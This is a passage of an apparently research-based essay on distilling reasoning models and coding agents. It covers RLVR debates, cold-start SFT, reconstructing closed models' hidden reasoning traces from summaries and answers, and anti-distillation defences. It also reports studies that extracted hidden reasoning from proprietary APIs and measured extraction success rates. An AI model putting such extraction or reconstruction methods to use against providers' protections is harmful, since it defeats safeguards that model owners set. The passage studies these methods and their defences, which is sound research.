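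A mode is a peak in a distribution, here a common way of answering. Minimising the forward divergence is mode-covering, because the student has to give some probability to everything the teacher does, even if some also lands on wrong answers between the modes. Minimising the reverse divergence is mode-seeking, because the student can put its probability on one good method and leave out the rest.

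Javaheri and colleagues prove that SFT on a teacher's sampled answers is a noisy version of minimising the forward divergence. Reinforcement learning has no teacher, but they show that adding a bonus for varied answers makes it equivalent to minimising the reverse divergence from an imaginary teacher that favours all correct answers equally. This fits their pass@k results, since a distilled student would solve more problems occasionally and a student trained by reinforcement learning would solve fewer problems more reliably, but they call the explanation speculative.

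### Does reinforcement learning create new ability?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already do, a follower with a good base model could get the same gains from its own training. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, the leader's traces may contain methods that the follower's model would never find.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared base models with their RLVR versions on maths, code and visual problems. The RLVR versions scored higher with a single attempt per problem, but the base models scored higher when both were given many attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32B base model led its RLVR version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base models also assigned high probability to the RLVR versions' answers, which suggested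 that they could already produce the same reasoning before RLVR.

With that many attempts, a model might reach a correct number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest problems the models had solved. For 24 of the 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. The code results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass several tests.

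Kim and colleagues confirmed that RLVR barely changed the share of MATH-500 problems solved within 256 attempts, which was 97.2% before training and 97.0% after. Their explanation is that when all the attempts at a hard problem fail, the easier problems in the batch determine the update, which may make the hard problem's rare solutions even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly finds the losses mainly on problems that the base model rarely solves.

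*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) objects that pass@256 is biased against RLVR. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 12.5%, and its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is already almost 1. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower the score on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data in their run, accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

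They also tracked individual problems. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved, so the gains did not show in the average. When they trained only on problems with no successes among the eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements in each step multiply. For example, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step solution about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 36% of the time. A model can therefore start solving problems it almost never solved before without learning any new kind of step.

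Researchers still disagree. A February survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the question unresolved. In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reported that RLVR changes a model's outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Most of these experiments use small models and short training runs, so they can't settle what happens at the frontier. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with more reinforcement learning would eventually surpass its base model.

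For a follower, the multiplication argument matters more than whether reinforcement learning creates new skills or only sharpens existing ones. Even if it only sharpens them, a leader that has sharpened them for longer will solve problems that the follower's model almost never solves, and the traces of those solutions are useful to the follower.

### What a distilled cold start is worth

The pass@k formula also shows why. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 56% chance of containing at least one success, and 64 attempts have about a 96% chance, so reinforcement learning will have successes to reward. If the model solves the problem on only 0.1% of its attempts, a group of 16 contains a success about 1.6% of the time. In the other 98.4% of cases, every attempt fails and the model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO.

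DeepSeek trained R1 on 32 questions per step, with 16 attempts at each. If the model solved each question 5% of the time, about 18 of the 32 would give it something to learn from. At 0.1%, only about one question every two steps would, though generating the attempts would take just as much compute.

Suppose that SFT on a teacher's traces raises a student's success rate from 0.1% to 5% on a fifth of the problems in a test. Reinforcement learning will then get a usable signal from those problems about 35 times as often, even though the student's overall score rises by only about one point and the distillation looks like a failure.

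In Javaheri's experiments, distillation alone added 2.9 points to the Gemma student's score. After reinforcement learning, however, the distilled version scored 6.8 points higher than the version that had skipped distillation, so measuring straight after SFT would have missed more than half of the benefit. Some of the improvement that appears during reinforcement learning may therefore depend on the earlier distillation, which complicates Lambert's judgement that distillation matters less now that SFT is only the start of a longer process.

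DeepSeek's own training shows that a cold start can need little data. R1's base model scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of the R1-Zero run. After SFT on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, an early version of R1 scored 59.0%, and the first round of reinforcement learning raised that to 74.0%.

More SFT is not always better. *SPEAR* (2026) varied the share of a maths dataset used for SFT before reinforcement learning on the rest, and a 4B Qwen model did best with 30%. This is probably because too much imitation makes the student's attempts too similar, leaving fewer alternatives to reinforce. The survey of SFT methods also reports that versions saved early in SFT make better starting points.

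### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Lambert noted that the OpenThoughts and Olmo projects have struggled to get better results from the strongest teachers. Javaheri and colleagues saw something similar when they changed the teacher of a 7B Qwen model that scored 70.0% before distillation.

| Teacher | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| 7B Qwen2.5 after reinforcement learning | 80.4 |
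| 14B Qwen2.5 after reinforcement learning | 80.1 |
| 14B Qwen2.5 distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.4 |

A teacher the same size as the student worked slightly better than one twice as large. Learning from Qwen3, a newer reasoning model, lowered the student's score by 15.6 points.

The limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may explain part of this drop. The student of Qwen3 still scored 83.5% on GSM8K, where solutions are short, but only about 40% on the two harder benchmarks. This pattern would fit a student that copied its teacher's long reasoning and ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. With a higher limit, it might have scored much better.

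Other causes are harder to remove. A teacher may skip steps that a smaller model needs but it doesn't, or rely on facts that the student never learned. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) raises this mismatch in knowledge, and suggests that a student may improve further by refining its own reasoning through reinforcement learning than by copying a teacher's. Imitation can also replace reasoning that worked for the student with reasoning it uses badly, much as SFT made nrehiew's bug-fixing model worse at general coding.

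A follower therefore can't assume that traces from the best available model will make the best training data. It has to try several teachers and, because of the cold-start effect, compare the students after reinforcement learning as well as before it. These comparisons require more training, but full traces at least give the follower material it can select from and adapt to its own model.

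## What answers and summaries teach when the reasoning is hidden

R1's students learned from its full reasoning traces, but customers of the leading closed models can't see the equivalent traces from those models. OpenAI has hidden its models' reasoning since it released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. Anthropic and Google showed theirs at first and stopped in 2025. Anthropic's *extended thinking*, a guide to the Claude 4 models, said the API returned a summary of the full thinking process. Summarising seems to have affected few requests at first, since as late as Claude Sonnet 4.5 Anthropic summarised only traces over a certain length, and most were short enough to appear in full.

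All three companies now send at most a summary of the reasoning, usually only on request, and OpenAI may require an organisation to be verified first. If premise 2 is right, a student model should learn little from the text that remains visible.

### How much a summary leaves out

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured the summaries of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. They could compare each summary's length with that of the hidden trace because the API reports the number of reasoning tokens billed. The median summary had about 592 tokens and the median compression was about fourfold, so a typical hidden trace was roughly 2,500 tokens long. Traces on hard problems can be ten times longer, and if the summaries don't grow in proportion, they leave out far more.

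The token counts also understate the loss, because a summary may describe steps without carrying them out. One of the questions gives two vectors, a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2), and asks for the number k that makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b. GPT-5.4 mini's summary lists a plan (compute the two vectors, set them in proportion, solve) and mentions making each step clear. It contains no calculations and gets the first step wrong by calling k the sum of a and b.

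The final answer to the same question contains all the algebra: the vectors (k − 3, 2k + 2) and (10, −4), the proportion, and the steps that solve it to get k = −1/3. A student could learn the method from this answer without seeing any hidden reasoning, but not how the model found the method or what the model does when its first idea fails. That hardly matters on an easy problem like this one, but finding the method may be most of the work on a hard problem.

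### An experiment with GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher

Zhang and colleagues then tested what a student model could learn from this visible text. They sent GPT-5.4 mini 10,000 questions on maths, science, programming and logic, which cost about $173. They trained two students on the responses, a 7B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model. Both had already had ordinary instruction training.

One group of students trained on the answers alone, a second on the summaries followed by the answers, and a third on reconstructed traces. A second model, another 7B Qwen, read the question, summary and answer and wrote a plausible version of the hidden reasoning. It had learned to do this from open models, whose full traces are available. The student then trained on the reconstructed trace and the real answer as if the teacher had written both.

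The table gives the percentage of problems each student solved. JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and maths questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. In the reconstruction rows, the second model had learned from R1's traces. The last row is a control in which the students trained on R1's traces and answers, with nothing from GPT-5.4 mini.

| Training text | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama | LiveCodeBench, Qwen | LiveCodeBench, Llama |
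|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 | 28.9 | 13.1 |
| Answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Summaries and answers | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Reconstructed traces | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 | 28.9 | 10.0 |
| Reconstructed without summaries | 71.8 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 9.7 |
| R1's traces only | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 | 33.2 | 9.8 |

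Training on the visible text made the students worse. Qwen's MATH500 score fell from 71.2% to 68.4% after training on answers, and to 19.8% when the summaries were included. Its score rose to 76.0% after training on reconstructed traces. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding the reasoning doesn't stop customers from stealing a model's reasoning ability.

### Why the visible text did so badly

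The 19.8% makes reconstruction look more effective than it is. Zhang and colleagues ran the same test with R1 as the teacher, using summaries of similar length and style, and Qwen's score did not collapse. Qwen scored 61.0% on MATH500 after training on R1's answers and 63.0% after training on R1's summaries and answers. The summaries may have taught Qwen to state a plan and then answer instead of working through the problem as it had before, but something else about GPT-5.4 mini's text must have caused the collapse.

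The coding scores suggest that part of the problem was format. Qwen solved 28.9% of LiveCodeBench problems before training, 25.4% after training on R1's answers and 0.8% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's. Training on 10,000 mostly correct answers is unlikely to have removed Qwen's ability to program. More likely, Qwen stopped writing programs in the form the test accepts. Zhang and colleagues also mention formatting differences as one reason for the weak coding results.

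A follower wouldn't release a model that training had made worse, so the fairer comparison is with the student before training. Against that baseline, reconstruction added 4.8 points for Qwen on MATH500 and 15.4 on JEEBench. For Llama, it added 10.3 points on MATH500 and 3.3 on JEEBench. On LiveCodeBench, it added nothing for Qwen and lowered Llama's score by 3.1 points.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reconstructed traces use a style of reasoning that suits maths but doesn't help with programming. A short program already shows most of the work that went into it, and models sometimes learned programming better from answers alone. On HumanEval+, a test of short Python functions, Llama solved 20.7% of problems when all its training examples included reconstructed traces and 51.2% when the programming examples contained only answers.

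Even the best students stayed far below GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 91.4% on MATH500, 85.1% on JEEBench and 66.9% on LiveCodeBench. Reconstruction closed about a quarter of Qwen's gap on the first two tests and none on the third. Students trained on R1's real traces fell just as far short of R1, so the hidden reasoning may not be the reason for the gap. The students were small models trained on only 10,000 examples, and they might not have done much better with GPT-5.4 mini's real traces.

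### How much came from the closed model

The control in the last row is the paper's most informative result. Students trained on R1's traces, with no contribution from GPT-5.4 mini, did about as well as students trained on reconstructions. Across the two students and three tests, training on reconstructions gave a higher score twice, a lower score three times and the same score once. One of the two higher scores was higher by 0.2 points.

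The other was Qwen's 76.0% against 72.2% on MATH500, which could be chance. On a test of 500 problems, a score near 75% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{500}} \approx 1.9\%$$

so a difference of 3.8 points between two students isn't strong evidence. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of questions, they also reported 77.6% for Qwen at 10,000, which suggests that results vary by a point or two between runs.

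Anyone can download R1, and it was about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests. A follower that already had R1's traces therefore gained little or nothing by paying for GPT-5.4 mini's outputs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect reconstruction to be most useful when the closed model is much stronger than any open model the follower can use.

They tried to simulate that situation by training the second model on a much weaker reasoner, a 1.5B student of R1. Reconstructed traces now did better than the weak model's own traces in five of six comparisons. On JEEBench, for example, Qwen scored 31.6% with reconstructed traces and 19.7% with the weak model's. GPT-5.4 mini's outputs clearly helped, even though the second model had never been trained on good reasoning.

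Even so, the benefit came from a supply of good answers, and those from R1, an open model, worked about as well as a closed model's. Qwen scored 36.3% on JEEBench when the same second model worked from R1's summaries and answers, and 31.6% when it worked from GPT-5.4 mini's. On MATH500, Qwen scored slightly lower with R1's, at 71.8% against 73.2%.

The gains were also modest. The weak model by itself scored 81.4% on MATH500, higher than any student in the table, so a follower that wanted a small model for competition maths could have downloaded it for free.

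With more questions, Qwen's MATH500 score rose from 67.0% at 5,000 (below its score before training) to 77.6% at 10,000 and 80.8% at 15,000. Its JEEBench score levelled off, going from 38.8% to 43.7% and then 44.5%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the students would have done with more of R1's traces instead. DeepSeek's 7B student, which had a maths-focused base model and 80 times as many examples, reached 92.8% on MATH500, so open traces also teach more in larger numbers.

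### What hiding the traces costs a copier

The experiments with R1 as the teacher are a better test of whether hiding the reasoning works, because R1's real traces are available for comparison. The table shows Qwen's scores. The second model again learned only from the weak 1.5B reasoner, since a follower with R1's traces would train on them directly.

| Training text from R1 | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
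|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| Traces reconstructed from answers | 66.4 | 29.7 | 26.2 |
| Traces reconstructed from summaries and answers | 71.8 | 36.3 | 30.9 |
| Real traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |

MATH500 isn't much use here because even the real traces raised Qwen's score by only a point. Zhang and colleagues think Alibaba had already optimised the model for this test. On JEEBench, the real traces added 15.4 points, traces reconstructed from summaries and answers added 8.0, and traces reconstructed from answers alone added 1.4.

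Zhang and colleagues describe the 36.3% as matching the 43.7%, which is generous. On these figures, if a provider hides its traces but shows summaries, a copier loses about half of the possible gain. If the provider also withholds the summaries, the copier loses most of the rest. That supports a weaker version of premise 2, in which hiding the reasoning reduces what a student learns but doesn't eliminate it. The evidence comes from only one small student on one test, and a better second model would recover more.

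Reconstructed traces can be useful even when they are inaccurate. With the weak reasoner's help, the reconstructions of R1's traces were 81% as long as the originals on average but overlapped only moderately with their wording (an F1 score of 53 out of 100, compared with 35 for a model with no training for the task). Training on the reconstructions sometimes worked better than training on the originals. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to R1's backtracking and dead ends, which a model that already has the answer can leave out.

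### Reconstruction from answers alone

Providers could respond by withholding summaries altogether, and two papers from late 2026 try to distill reasoning without them. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B Qwen model to reconstruct traces from the question and answer. For each question-answer pair, the model learned to prefer the trace that an open model from the DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM or Qwen family had actually written over one that another model had made up afterwards.

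The closed teacher was GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, and the student was a 1.5B Qwen base model. The table compares the result with those from applying the same method to answers from open models.

| Training text | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 15.0 |
| Luna's answers | 42.8 | 23.4 |
| Traces reconstructed from Luna's answers | 51.8 | 29.8 |
| Traces reconstructed from DeepSeek's answers | 57.9 | 33.2 |
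| Traces reconstructed from Kimi's answers | 53.3 | 27.6 |
| Traces reconstructed from GLM's answers | 52.6 | 29.4 |

Luna's answers alone produced well over half of the improvement, whereas in Zhang's experiments training on answers did harm. The difference is probably due to the starting point, since Shen's student was a base model that hadn't learned to answer questions in the expected form. It scored 0.2% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would give 25%. Almost any set of well-formatted answers would have raised its scores. When it was trained on DeepSeek's answers, a quarter of the data was enough for nearly 80% of its gain on GSM8K. Its scores on GPQA, another multiple-choice test, rose but never reached the level of guessing.

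As with GPT-5.4 mini, the closed teacher wasn't better than the open ones. The student did best with DeepSeek's answers, and Luna's were about as useful as Kimi's or GLM's. Some of what the student learned may have come from the 4B model that filled in the steps, since that model is a capable reasoner itself. Training a student on solutions the 4B model wrote without a teacher's answer would show how much, but Shen and colleagues don't report such a test.

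The reconstructed traces show that an answer contains some information about the reasoning behind it. A judge model compared a model's real trace with two reconstructions, one based on that model's own answer and the other on a different model's answer to the same problem. It picked the reconstruction based on the model's own answer as the closer match 57 to 65% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The judge may have relied on clues as superficial as notation or phrasing.

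Shen and colleagues also tried Zhang's method without summaries, and it did much worse than their own. With DeepSeek's answers, the student scored 28.5% on GSM8K, up only slightly from 27.2% before training. They may not have gotten the best out of a rival method, but the result suggests that reconstruction is fragile and that success with one student doesn't guarantee success with another.

*RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied answer-only reconstruction to more recent closed models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1. The paper checked its system on a single maths problem and reported no results for a student model, so it shows that a model can write a plausible trace for a frontier model's answer, but not that a student model learns anything from that trace.

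Strong students may also have trouble. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) studied the common shortcut of showing a model the correct answer to a problem it can't solve and having it write reasoning that ends there. Training a strong reasoning model on traces it had written this way sharply lowered its accuracy. The traces justified the answer instead of deriving it, often stating it early. Filtering for correct answers can't catch this, because every trace ends in the correct answer. The same problem appeared in eight models from four families.

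Reconstruction also works backwards from an answer. It may avoid some of the harm, because the damage came from telling the model to argue towards the answer rather than from showing it the answer, and the second models in Zhang's and Shen's work had learned from genuine traces. But the student models in that work were weak reasoners, so training on invented reasoning could do them little harm. A follower's main model already reasons well, and replacing its own working methods with invented ones could easily make it worse.

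None of these experiments tests the case that matters most for premise 2, a closed teacher that can solve problems no open model can. The second model would then have to explain an answer it couldn't have found. It may succeed if the answer contains a full derivation, as in the vector problem. But a single number that took 50,000 tokens of search to find gives it little information to work from, and its explanation may well be wrong even if it is fluent. A follower could still use the number to check its own model's attempts in reinforcement learning.

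### Real traces and attempts to get them

OpenAI has published a more direct comparison. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that students the company trained on coding and defensive security tasks learned more from exact traces than from summaries. The advantage remained after SFT and a small amount of reinforcement learning, so a follower couldn't easily make up for the missing traces with a short run of its own. O'Shei doesn't give the size of the difference, and OpenAI was using the result to justify its restrictions. Still, the comparison covers coding, where Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from reconstruction.

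Premise 2 also depends on hidden reasoning staying hidden. In 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered hidden traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*), but couldn't repeat this after they told the companies. O'Shei reports OpenAI's figures from one of its internal tests, in which attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

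A follower may therefore have been able to train on real reasoning traces from closed models until quite recently, and Lambert believes some did. The premise that the reasoning is hidden fits the newest models better than older ones, and it will no longer hold for the newest models if someone finds another way to extract their reasoning.

The added protection also creates problems for other customers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, which explains the company's API changes to counter distillation, says that some legitimate software will need adjusting. Developers can use a stopgap in the meantime, but it may significantly increase the number of output tokens they pay for. O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning more generally, because customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents. The first sign that an agent has gone wrong is often in its reasoning, and a customer who can't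 read that reasoning may not notice until the agent has done something destructive.

### Altering the outputs instead of hiding them

A provider that wants to show its reasoning could alter the text so that people can follow it but student models learn badly from it. An early method, antidistillation sampling, changes how the teacher picks its tokens so that its answers stay correct but its reasoning is hard to imitate. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that this can produce obvious flaws, such as a trace that switches to another language partway through an English question. Its own method is meant to keep the text fluent, and adds a small trained component with adjustable strength to the teacher.

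*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the teacher's reasoning traces before the customer sees them, without changing the teacher itself. This lowered students' accuracy by up to 61.3%. Stronger students lost more, perhaps because they learned the corrupted reasoning better. If this pattern holds at larger scales, the method would work best against the followers that providers worry about most.

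Hartman and Choraria (2026) point out in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that degraded traces undermine users' trust and are statistically recognisable, so a copier can filter them out or ask again. Their method removes a few sentences that strongly influence the model's output but repeat information found elsewhere in the trace, so a reader can still follow the reasoning. It consistently hindered student models of 1B to 3B parameters learning from teachers of up to 12B.

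One weakness of these defences is that followers rarely stop at SFT, and Javaheri and colleagues argue that such defences break easily after reinforcement learning. A student that has learned bad habits from a doctored trace can lose them once a checker starts scoring the student's own attempts, so a defence that looks strong straight after SFT may be much less effective after reinforcement learning.

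A copier can also ignore the reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues note that reconstructing the reasoning requires only correct answers, so altering the traces doesn't affect it. Altering the answers would, but customers are paying for correct answers. The same applies to an agent's work, since its commands have to run and its edits have to fix the bug.

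## Why copying an agent over a long task differs from copying an answer

Since a provider can't hide or corrupt an agent's commands and edits, premise 3 depends on long tasks being hard to learn by imitation. The usual reason for expecting this is compounding error.

Suppose a student is trained by SFT on a teacher's successful bug fixes, and the teacher never opened a wrong file in any of them. If the student opens the wrong file on a new bug, no training example shows what to do next. The student is then more likely to make a second mistake, which puts it in a situation even less like its training examples. A long written answer can go wrong in the same way, because each token depends on the ones before it. But an agent also changes the files it is working on and reads the results of its own commands, so one bad edit can alter everything it sees afterwards.

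### How the cost grows with the length of the task

The classic result predates language models. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the student picks a different action from the teacher in the situations the teacher encounters. Let $T$ be the number of steps and $J$ the expected cost of the whole task, where each step costs at most 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imitation can grow with the square of the task's length:

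$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square appears because the student can make its first mistake at any of the $T$ steps and then get every later step wrong. If it errs with probability 0.1% per step and never recovers, it gets about 5 steps wrong on average in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of wrong steps.

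The growth can be much slower if the teacher corrects the student on the student's own attempts. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger that does this. The student attempts the task, the teacher labels each situation the student reached with the action it would have taken there, and the student retrains on all the data collected so far. After several rounds, the training data includes the situations that the student's own mistakes lead to. The bound for a student trained on its own situations is

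$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the student's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within three steps, $u$ is about 3. An error rate of 0.1% then adds at most 0.3 to the cost of a 100-step task and 0.6 to that of a 200-step task. But some mistakes are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first.

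### Reliability over 100 steps

Small differences in reliability compound over an agent's task, as they do over a long maths solution. If each of $T$ steps fails independently with probability $\epsilon$, the chance of completing the task is $(1-\epsilon)^T$. Over 100 steps, an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right succeeds about 90% of the time, while one that gets 99% right succeeds about 37% of the time. Over 500 steps, the figures are about 61% and less than 1%. A student that copies its teacher almost perfectly at each step can therefore be far worse at the whole task.

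The calculation unrealistically assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. Errors tend to cluster in hard tasks. If the agent makes no errors on half the tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average per-step reliability is still 99%, but it completes about 57% of the tasks instead of 37%.

Repairing mistakes makes an even bigger difference. A coding agent can run the tests, see that its edit broke something and undo it. On a 100-step task, an agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of them succeeds about 90% of the time, as often as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none. It therefore matters a lot whether a follower's student model learns to recover. A teacher's trajectories include some recoveries, because the teacher also makes mistakes, but few from the mistakes that only a weaker model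 would make.

### When imitation does better than the worst case

Ross and Bagnell's bound is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the error from plain imitation can grow only linearly with task length, under conditions that partly match how developers train language models. The student has to use the same weights at every step and train with the SFT loss. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, students did no worse relative to the teacher in longer episodes, after adjusting the score for length.

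Two of the other conditions are harder to meet. The linear result assumes a teacher that always takes the same action in the same situation, but language models pick their tokens partly at random. For a random teacher, growth can still be quadratic unless mistakes are recoverable. The student must also be able in principle to reproduce the teacher's behaviour exactly, which a much smaller model may not be able to do.

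Correction by the teacher doesn't always help either. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, without further assumptions, no algorithm avoids quadratic growth in error, even if it can ask the teacher what to do at any step. Foster and colleagues argue that the benefits of correction seen in practice must come from features that existing theory describes too coarsely. The theory therefore allows imitation of agents to succeed or fail, and only experiments can show which happens.

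### What a follower can do with a visible trajectory

There is also good reason to expect agents to be easier to copy than chatbots, because so much of their work is visible. The record of a bug fix shows which files the agent searched, what it tried, which tests failed and what it changed in response. Each step is a training example that pairs a situation with the teacher's choice. Some of the reasoning is also easy to guess from the actions, since an agent that searches for a function's name is probably checking whether that function causes the bug.

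A follower can train on recorded trajectories without rerunning anything, because the observations, such as search results, are already in the record. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), which describes a pair of research agents, divides each trajectory into thoughts, actions and observations, and applies the SFT loss only to the thoughts and actions. A follower copying a closed agent has the actions and observations but lacks most of the thoughts.

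A follower can also check whether a trajectory worked, which is harder with an essay or a piece of advice. It runs the project's tests on the finished files and discards the attempts that fail. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for maths and search tasks, reports that 15,748 of the 22,309 command-line trajectories assembled for one experiment (71%) passed the checker. But filtering this way requires an environment with a checker for every task.

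A trajectory can pass the tests and still be poor training material. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found that some successful agents had repeated the same action three times in a row or read files in small chunks for 20 or more steps. Such trajectories made up only 3.6% of those for the larger student model. That student solved 36.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, when trained with them and 40.0% when trained without them.

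A follower also cannot add trajectories to its training data unchanged. *ZGCM-1* reports that mismatched tool formats substantially reduced an agent's performance, so a follower has to convert a rival's tool calls into its own format. The paper also reports that a model trained on agent data alone was a worse agent than one trained on a mix of agent data and ordinary instructions, because it lost some of the general skills that agent work depends on.

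### Students that drift away from their teacher

Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far two student coding agents, with 7B and 32B parameters, drift from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose trajectories they were trained on. They ran both students and Claude repeatedly on ten bugs, converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers representing its content, and calculated the distance between the students' histories and Claude's. The distance fell slightly over the first ten turns, rose sharply until about turn 30 and then kept rising steadily. Compounding error would produce this pattern, although a history that differs from Claude's isn't necessarily worse.

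A better test is whether correcting the drift helps. The researchers let the student start each task, then had the teacher take over at a random turn within the first 30. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the teacher, Claude, found and fixed it. They kept the trajectories that passed the tests and trained the student only on the teacher's turns.

The 32B student had already learned from 2,000 full Claude trajectories and solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Training it on another 3,000 full trajectories raised this to 36.0%, while training it instead on a smaller mixture of 961 takeovers and 961 full trajectories raised it to 39.0%. A 3-point gap on 500 tasks could be chance, but takeovers also beat full trajectories with the 7B student, by about 14% in relative terms.

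Training the student on its own successes did not replace the teacher's corrections. When Lauffer and colleagues trained the 32B student on tasks it had solved by itself, its performance fell severely, even after they removed the failed and repetitive attempts.

So compounding error seems to affect these agents, but it doesn't prevent them from learning. Training on full trajectories improved the student considerably, and adding corrections improved it somewhat more. But these tasks took up to about 80 turns, and the problem could be worse for agents that work for many hours.

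### Buying a few steps at a time

A developer copying a rival's closed model can collect corrections from it using only the text it outputs. The developer can let its own agent work until it runs into difficulty, send the history to the rival's model, and record what that model does next.

This can be cheaper than buying whole trajectories. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), researchers from Stanford and New York University trained an 8B Qwen student on 1,520 full demonstrations of command-line tasks by GLM-4.6, an open model they used through an API. The student then attempted 760 of these tasks, and GLM-4.6 took over at a random point for three turns. After retraining on these short continuations and the 760 matching demonstrations, the student scored 5.4 points higher than the best student trained on full demonstrations alone, even though the researchers tried up to 15,209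 demonstrations. The teacher's work cost 83% less. The test had only 70 tasks, so the true advantage could be from about 0.4 to 10.4 points.

Three teacher turns scored 7.8 points higher than one and cost only 11% more. One turn may be too short to show how to recover from an error. It is also poor value, because the teacher has to read the whole history before its first action, and the provider charges much less for rereading that text on later turns. Letting the teacher finish the task added no clear benefit over three turns. By that stage, the teacher is mostly working in situations created by its own earlier actions.

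The study also compared this method with on-policy distillation, which requires the teacher's token probabilities. In a simulated household where the agent must find and use objects, a student trained on three-step continuations completed 77.2% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms. A student trained by on-policy distillation completed 72.2% with about the same amount of computing, and did little better after twelve times as much training. In this test, a follower that could buy only the teacher's text would have been at no disadvantage.

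On a question-answering task with a search tool, reinforcement learning took roughly 4.5 to 5.6 times as much compute as training on the teacher's short continuations to bring the student to the same score. All these students had only 0.5B to 8B parameters, and none of the tasks allowed more than 50 steps. A closed teacher would also return less of its reasoning than GLM-4.6 does, so students might learn less from its continuations. Still, the results weaken the argument that a follower can only train on recordings of a teacher that never makes mistakes.

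### What 100,000 trajectories can teach

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, at a scale closer to a real developer's. The experiment trained Qwen3-32B by SFT on 100,000 full trajectories from GLM-4.7, another open model. The tasks came from software bugs and questions people had posted about Linux and a cryptocurrency. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

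| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 29.1 | 54.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.5 | 26.2 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 28.9 | 32.4 |
| BFCL (calling tools) | 68.3 | 85.9 |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 6.8 | 47.8 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 9.7 | 23.6 |
| FinanceAgent (financial research) | 9.3 | 44.0 |
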